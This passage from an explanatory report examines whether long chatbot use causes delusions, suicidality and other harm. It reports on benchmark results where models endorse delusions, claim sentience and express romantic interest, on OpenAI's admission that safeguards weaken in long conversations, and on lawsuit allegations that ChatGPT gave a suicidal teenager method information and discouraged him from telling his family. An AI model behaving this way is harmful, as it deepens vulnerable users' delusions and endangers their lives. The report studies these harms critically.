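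After the debate, GPT-5 changed its answer to 54.7% of the questions, DeepSeek V3.1 to 44.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-OSS-120B to about a quarter each. GPT-5 moved an average of 29 points away from its original position on a scale from 0 to 100. That is twice as far as the AI in the 2026 persuasion trials moved people, although Geng and colleagues had chosen issues on which models tend to disagree.

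The researchers also gave the models practical tasks in which each option implied a position. When one model tried to persuade another, stated positions changed early in the conversation, but choices in the tasks kept changing as the number of rounds rose from two to ten. A test that measures only stated opinions could therefore miss later changes in what a model does.

Even without an attempt to persuade it, Grok 4 changed its position on 27.2% of political questions after reading up to 80,000 words of political writing. Removing the sentences most relevant to a question had no consistent effect, so the overall slant of the text seems to have mattered more than particular facts. Some of the changes may be due to chance, since models can give different answers when asked the same question twice. The experiment also used other models as debating partners, which may argue more persistently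 than most users.

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on the day Raine's parents sued, that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade in long ones. The company gave the example of a chatbot that first refers a suicidal user to a hotline but, after many messages over a long period, gives an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

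OpenAI announced soon afterwards that it would route some conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which it says follow safety guidelines more consistently. According to *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI had also added reminders to take breaks and instructed its models not to affirm ungrounded beliefs that may be linked to mental distress. The company estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in a new set of difficult long conversations.

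OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes training ChatGPT to recognise risks that emerge gradually. It also introduces safety summaries, which are short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into later ones for a limited time. In long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others.

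All these figures come from OpenAI's own tests. The company gives no starting rates for the 2026 improvements, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. It's also unclear whether 95% reliability refers to replies or to whole conversations. If it refers to replies and failures are independent, someone who raised the subject 20 times in equally difficult circumstances would have a 64% chance of getting at least one unsafe reply.

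### How newer models respond to delusional conversations

In an independent test, *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages from 18 of the users' logs. They had a newer model write the chatbot's next reply at every point in each excerpt, then used GPT-5.1 to check the replies for 16 kinds of behaviour. For each reply, they gave the model the original conversation up to that point, without its own earlier replies.

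The table shows results for some of the newest models tested and for GPT-4o, which wrote most of the original replies. The figures are percentages of replies in excerpts chosen because the original chatbot had shown the behaviour, so they don't indicate how often it occurs in ordinary use.

| Model | Endorses a delusion | Claims or implies sentience | Expresses romantic interest | Discourages self-harm |
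|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 13.9 | 21.1 | 70.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 27.3 | 31.1 | 47.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 50.2 | 59.2 | 37.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 66.2 | 71.9 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 36.7 | 45.4 | 50.0 | 30.0 |
| Original replies | 85.4 | 81.1 | 90.8 | 28.0 |

The models differed widely, and newer ones weren't always better. GPT-4o showed more delusional behaviour than the older GPT-4 Turbo, while GPT-5.4 showed far less than either. GPT-5.4 discouraged self-harm in only 70% of replies but didn't facilitate it in any. Companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

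When Moore and colleagues added the 350 messages that came before an excerpt, the share of GPT-5.4's replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Some of that rise may be due to a difference in the conversations tested, because the longer test included only those with at least 350 earlier messages.

The researchers also estimated the effect of conversation length after adjusting for how often the earlier replies had shown the same behaviour. Each additional 100 messages raised delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and relationship behaviour, such as expressions of love, by about 6 points. The same increase lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about 4 points. They found no clear effect on sycophancy or facilitating harm. If the effect is proportional to length, the 14 messages of a typical trial would raise delusional behaviour by only about half a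 point, which a short test would almost certainly miss.

The test measures how a model responds after another chatbot has encouraged a delusion, not whether the new model would have encouraged it too. The ability to recover from such a conversation matters if a chatbot's earlier messages are as influential as they appear to be in the logs. But because the new model's replies never feed into later turns, the test can't show whether one good reply would have changed the rest of the conversation.

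The test also left out features of commercial chatbots, such as memory, hidden instructions and the routing of sensitive conversations. GPT-4o endorsed delusions much less often in the test than in the original logs. The missing features could explain part of that gap, but the researchers had also picked excerpts in which the original chatbot behaved badly, so a second attempt would probably have looked better anyway. Memory had no detectable effect on wellbeing in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, but that trial didn't study delusional conversations.

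## Whether long use causes the harm or follows from it

If a chatbot's safeguards weaken as a conversation gets longer, the people who talk to it most face the greatest risk. But someone who is already becoming ill may also talk to a chatbot more, so the thousands of messages in the crisis cases could be a result of the crisis. Heavy use and illness could also make each other worse. The evidence so far can't show how much each effect contributes, mainly because researchers know about the heavy users who came to harm and very little about those who didn't.

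### Three explanations for the same message counts

The case for accumulated influence rests mostly on timing. Many of the people in the crisis cases used a chatbot for homework, recipes or work long before anything went wrong. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a clinical viewpoint, describes a minority of users who drift over days or weeks towards delusions or a suicidal crisis, rarely with a single tipping point. Some psychiatrists expect long conversations to prove to be a risk factor for psychosis, according to Landymore's summary of a Wall Street Journal report for the website Futurism. One of them, Joe Pierre of the University of California, San Francisco, thinks doctors should ask why a person happened to become psychotic while using a chatbot.

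Heavy use could instead be a symptom, as Pierre's colleague Karthik Sarma explains in UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. He mentions a patient who takes a lot of showers when becoming manic, although the showers don't cause the mania. People in a manic state often sleep little and talk a great deal, and a chatbot will answer at any hour, so sending ChatGPT 700 messages a day could be a symptom of mania. Sarma presents this as one of several possibilities and calls the question a "chicken and egg" problem.

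Heavy users may also have been more vulnerable before they began using chatbots. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites emerging evidence that people at raised risk of psychosis are more prone to problematic use of digital media in general. The psychiatrist John Torous told TIME that a chatbot alone is unlikely to induce psychosis in someone with no genetic, social or other risk factors, but added that people may not know they have such risk factors. His view is consistent with the possibility that a chatbot could trigger illness in a person at risk.

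Other clinicians think vulnerability and chatbot use act on each other. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose that a user's vulnerabilities and habits interact with a chatbot's sycophancy and false statements. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* calls a similar process a delusional feedback loop. In Futurism's *Losing Touch*, the psychiatrist Keith Sakata calls AI "the trigger, but not the gun", and lists sleep loss, drugs and mood episodes as other factors that lead up to a psychotic break.

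Such a loop could affect two people very differently. Suppose a bad week raises someone's distress by 10 points, each point adds 0.2 hours of chatbot use a day, and each extra hour adds 2 points of distress the following week. The 10 points lead to 2 extra hours a day, which lead to 4 points the next week, then 1.6, and the distress dies away. If each extra hour adds 5.5 points for a second person, the same bad week leads to 11 points, then 12.1, and more than 21 after eight weeks. The second person's heavy use both results from distress and causes more of it.

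A feedback loop, in which heavy use and symptoms worsen each other, fits the known cases best, since many of them combine an older vulnerability with a sudden rise in use. It is also the hardest explanation to refute, because it is consistent with use rising before symptoms in one case and after them in another. It leaves open whether the chatbot's contribution was slight or decisive.

### What each side argues in the Raine case

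The lawsuit over Adam Raine's death raises the question of whether accumulated ChatGPT use or prior illness led to it. Edelson PC, the family's law firm, alleges that OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content on 12 February 2025 and told ChatGPT only to take extra care. The lawyers write that Raine's use then "skyrocketed", citing the rise in his daily chats between January and April and a tenfold increase in messages containing self-harm language. They also say ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Raine did.

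These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Comparing January with April can't show whether the rise began before or after 12 February, though daily counts could. The number of mentions is also ambiguous, because it includes replies that refer someone to a suicide hotline.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes the company's court filing, which says Raine told the chatbot about recurring suicidal thoughts and other risk factors from several years before he first used it. The company also says ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI says it has given the court the transcripts under seal and argues that the complaint quotes his chats selectively. The family's lawyer, J. Eli Wade-Scott, told the fact-checking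 site PolitiFact (Tuquero, 2025) that it was disingenuous of OpenAI to shift liability.

The complaint against OpenAI contains good evidence that Raine's vulnerability came before his use of ChatGPT. It quotes him telling ChatGPT, shortly before he died at 16, that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. This supports OpenAI on that point, but it doesn't show what would have happened without ChatGPT. About five years of suicidal thoughts can't explain on their own why he died in April 2025.

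The family's timeline also doesn't rule out that his condition was getting worse for other reasons and that he turned to the chatbot more as it did. According to the complaint, for example, his grandmother and his dog had recently died.

Some of the most serious allegations don't depend on accumulated use. The lawyers say that ChatGPT gave Raine information about methods and discouraged him from letting his family find out. A single reply like that could do harm, even early in a conversation. But OpenAI has said that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, which suggests that such replies become more likely as a conversation grows.

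### How heavy users can look endangered when use has no effect

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 users and no effect on anyone's mental health. 1,000 of the users are in crisis for unrelated reasons. They sleep badly and want someone to talk to, so 900 of them are among the chatbot's 10,000 heavy users.

| | Users | In crisis | Share in crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 10,000 | 900 | 9% |
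| Everyone else | 990,000 | 100 | About 0.01% |

Heavy users are about 900 times as likely to be in crisis, even though the chatbot harmed nobody. Selection alone has produced a steep dose-response relation.

The example assumes extreme selection, with 90% of people in crisis writing heavily compared with less than 1% of other users. If selection were weaker and only 200 of the 1,000 people in crisis were among the 10,000 heavy users, heavy users would still be about 25 times as likely as other users to be in crisis.

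Selection can also hide real harm. In the original numbers, 9,100 heavy users would be well if long use did no harm. If long use caused a crisis in one in 1,000 of them, it would add about nine cases and raise the rate among heavy users from 9.0% to 9.1%, which hardly anyone would notice. But if the same pattern held among 800 million users, there would be about 7,300 more crises.

Separating the people who were already in crisis from everyone else would make the gap in this example disappear, but real data rarely show who was already unwell when their heavy use began. For the same reason, it is hard to interpret the worse outcomes among people who chose to use ChatGPT more in the trial by Fang and colleagues. Therapy records have a related problem, since patients who improve quickly tend to leave early.

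### The heavy users nobody counts

A reporter who interviewed all 1,000 people in crisis in the example would find that nine in ten were heavy users. Only 9% of heavy users are in crisis, but the reporter could not calculate that without also knowing about the 9,100 who are not, and those users have no reason to contact a journalist, a lawyer or a support group. The reporter could therefore easily overestimate the danger of heavy use.

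Research on chat logs also lacks data on heavy users who were not harmed. Someone who had exchanged 20,000 messages about gardening would probably not have volunteered for the study by Moore and colleagues. Even if they had, the study kept only logs with signs of delusion.

The way cases come to light may also make them look more alike than they are. A family that finds thousands of messages on a phone has reason to suspect the chatbot and plenty of evidence for a lawsuit. If someone became ill after three short conversations, the family might never make the connection, so low-dose cases could be missing from the record even if they were common.

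AI companies could fill much of this gap because they hold the logs of users who came to no harm. Moore and colleagues ask them to share anonymised data with independent researchers and health authorities, including data on worrying patterns of use that led to no reported harm.

### What OpenAI's estimates show

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated what percentage of ChatGPT users showed signs of serious distress in a given week. The last column shows its percentages multiplied by 800 million, the number of weekly users that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave that month. Tuquero did this calculation for the first two rows.

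| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row. For suicide, OpenAI counted only explicit signs when it estimated the share of users, but it also counted implicit signs when it estimated the share of messages.

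OpenAI warns that its detection system has to tolerate some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases. Because those cases are rare, even a small error rate can greatly change the estimate. Suppose that 30 in every 100,000 users really show signs of psychosis or mania, and the system finds them all but wrongly flags one in 2,500 of the others. It would flag 70 people, or 0.07%, and 40 of them would be false alarms. The system could also miss real cases, which would make the estimate too low.

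Even an accurate count wouldn't show that ChatGPT caused any of these problems. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so many would show signs of psychosis or suicidal thinking in any given week even if it had no effect on them. OpenAI gives no comparison with similar people who don't use ChatGPT.

The estimates also leave out dose, because OpenAI didn't publish how much users with signs of psychosis or mania used ChatGPT. If they sent an average number of messages, about one in seven of those messages showed such signs, but if they sent ten times the average, only about one in 70 did. OpenAI doesn't seem to have updated the percentages since, and it warned that later figures might not be comparable, so even a new estimate might not reveal a trend.

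### What Danish psychiatric records show

Unlike press reports and lawsuits, health records include patients whether or not anyone suspects that a chatbot harmed them. Aarhus University's *New research* describes how Olsen and colleagues searched more than 10 million clinical notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 alternative spellings. The notes covered 53,974 people who had contact with psychiatric services in one Danish region between September 2022 and June 2025.

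The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers read the notes independently and judged that a chatbot might have harmed 38 patients. The most common problems were delusions (11 patients), suicidality or self-harm (6) and eating disorders (5). Another 32 patients appeared to use chatbots constructively, for instance to learn about their condition or for company.

The 38 patients are 0.07% of everyone in the records. OpenAI's estimate for psychosis and mania is also 0.07%, but the match is a coincidence. OpenAI counted signs of illness among users in a single week, while the Danish researchers counted possible harm among psychiatric patients over nearly three years.

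Staff didn't routinely ask patients about chatbots, so the real number of cases could be much higher. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the researchers, calls the cases they found "the tip of the iceberg". But the researchers used a broad definition of possible harm, which included delusions about the chatbot itself. A patient who believed that ChatGPT was spying on them could count even if they had hardly used it.

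Staff mentioned chatbots in the notes more often over time. That could mean that more patients were coming to harm, but more people were also using chatbots, and staff may have become more likely to write about them after seeing news reports.

Østergaard told Healthcare in Europe that a causal link is difficult to prove. The records don't show what would have happened to these patients without a chatbot, and the results don't include how much they used one. Because the patients were all already in contact with psychiatric services, the results also provide little evidence on whether long use can make a healthy person ill.

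### What the order of events adds

A cause has to come before its effect, so dates can rule out some explanations. If someone's use rose only after they became deluded, the rise can't have started the delusion. For instance, Jacob Irwin's busiest days with ChatGPT came after he had told his mother about his supposed discovery. If use rose well before the first sign of trouble, accumulated exposure becomes a more plausible cause.

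*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a case that fits this order. A 13-year-old girl arrived at a London emergency department after seven days of cold symptoms, total insomnia, confusion and strange behaviour. She had delusions of grandeur and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. Her parents found thousands of messages with a chatbot, starting three months earlier. When she asked about past lives and ancestral practices, the chatbot's replies suggested that she had supernatural powers.

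The content of the woman's delusions and her three months of chatbot use beforehand suggest that the chatbot contributed to her sudden illness. But she also had a mild fever and hadn't slept, so an infection or the insomnia could have contributed too. Her questions about past lives may have been ordinary curiosity or an early symptom.

Early symptoms are a general problem for this kind of evidence. Psychosis often follows a prodrome, a period of milder changes such as withdrawal, poor sleep and unusual ideas, which can last for months. The prodrome typically occurs in adolescence or early adulthood, when people also use generative AI most. Someone may start talking to a chatbot more because friends have begun to seem hostile, long before anyone else notices they are ill. Heavy use would then appear in the log before the first recorded symptom, even though the illness came first.

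The answer also depends on which event counts as the start. In Raine's case, suicidal thoughts began years before he used ChatGPT, if his account is right, but his use had already risen by the time of the suicide attempts in March 2025. OpenAI starts its argument from the suicidal thoughts, while the family starts from the rise in use.

Changes after someone stops using a chatbot are also evidence, but they are hard to interpret. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* suggests that clinicians consider restricting a patient's access to chatbots during acute psychotic illness. If the patient then recovers, the improvement may come from the restriction, medication, sleep or the drugs leaving their body. In the case it describes, the doctors regarded the chatbot as one of several interacting factors and not the primary cause.

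Case reports suggest explanations, but other studies have to test them. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe in detail a chatbot user who developed psychosis for the first time, but they consider it unclear how often such cases are new illness and how often they are existing problems made worse. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review, concludes that the evidence can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

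### Studies that could separate cause from selection

Researchers could test this most directly by recruiting people who already talk to a chatbot for hours a day and randomly limiting some of them to, say, 30 minutes. If the limited group then slept better or became less certain of false beliefs, long use was causing some of the harm. Such a trial is easier to justify ethically than one that makes people talk for longer, but some participants would get around the limit by switching to another chatbot. The trials by Kirk, Fang, Guingrich and their co-authors, which lasted three or four weeks, didn't test such limits.

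Crises are rare, so a trial that limits chatbot use would need many participants to measure the effect on them. If long use doubled a person's yearly risk from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, researchers would need about 23,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An AI company could easily reach that number, for instance by showing break reminders to a randomly chosen half of its heavy users.

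Researchers can also randomly encourage people to use a chatbot more, by paying them or giving them a free subscription. Not everyone will respond, so they divide the difference in outcomes by the difference in use:

effect per extra minute = difference in average outcome ÷ difference in average daily minutes

If the encouraged group uses the chatbot for 30 more minutes a day and scores 0.6 points higher on loneliness, each extra daily minute adds 0.02 points. This calculation is valid only if the encouragement affects loneliness through use alone, but encouragement in the form of a cash payment might cheer people up by itself. The result also applies only to people who respond to encouragement, who may be quite different from those who already use the chatbot heavily.

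Guingrich and Graziano came close to testing whether long use causes harm by randomly assigning people to use Replika or play word games, but their trial was far too small to detect rare harm.

Abrupt product changes can serve as natural experiments, because they alter many people's use on the same day for reasons unrelated to those people's health. Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, said that users under 18 could no longer chat with them directly as of November 2025. Researchers could compare how the rate of crises changed after that date among users aged 16 and 17 and among users aged 18 and 19. If it fell by 12 per 100,000 in the younger group and by 5 in the older one, the estimated effect of the ban would be a reduction of 7 per 100,000. Teenagers who lied about their age or moved to another app would make the estimate too small.

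Most changes are less useful for studying dose because they affect the chatbot's behaviour as well as the amount of use. They may also be short-lived. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a less personal model in August 2025 but brought it back within a day after users protested, according to Futurism. The Raine family's argument about 12 February is an informal version of this method applied to one person, so it has no comparison group.

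Linking chat logs to health records would help fill the gap in data on heavy users who stayed well. With consent, researchers could follow a large group that included such people, and compare each person's chatbot use in the weeks before a diagnosis with their use in earlier months. This comparison would remove the effect of lasting differences between people, such as a family history of psychosis, but not the effect of a developing illness.

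Records of other activities could help show whether long chatbot use causes the harm or follows from it. If someone's web searches, texts and online shopping rose as early and as steeply as their chatbot messages, the messages would look more like the showers in Sarma's example. If the messages rose first, the chatbot would be more likely to have caused the harm.

So far, researchers have mostly had either chat logs without official diagnoses, as Moore and colleagues did, or medical records without chat logs, as the Danish researchers did. A new study of chat logs by UCSF and Stanford University may help explain how heavy use and psychosis are connected.
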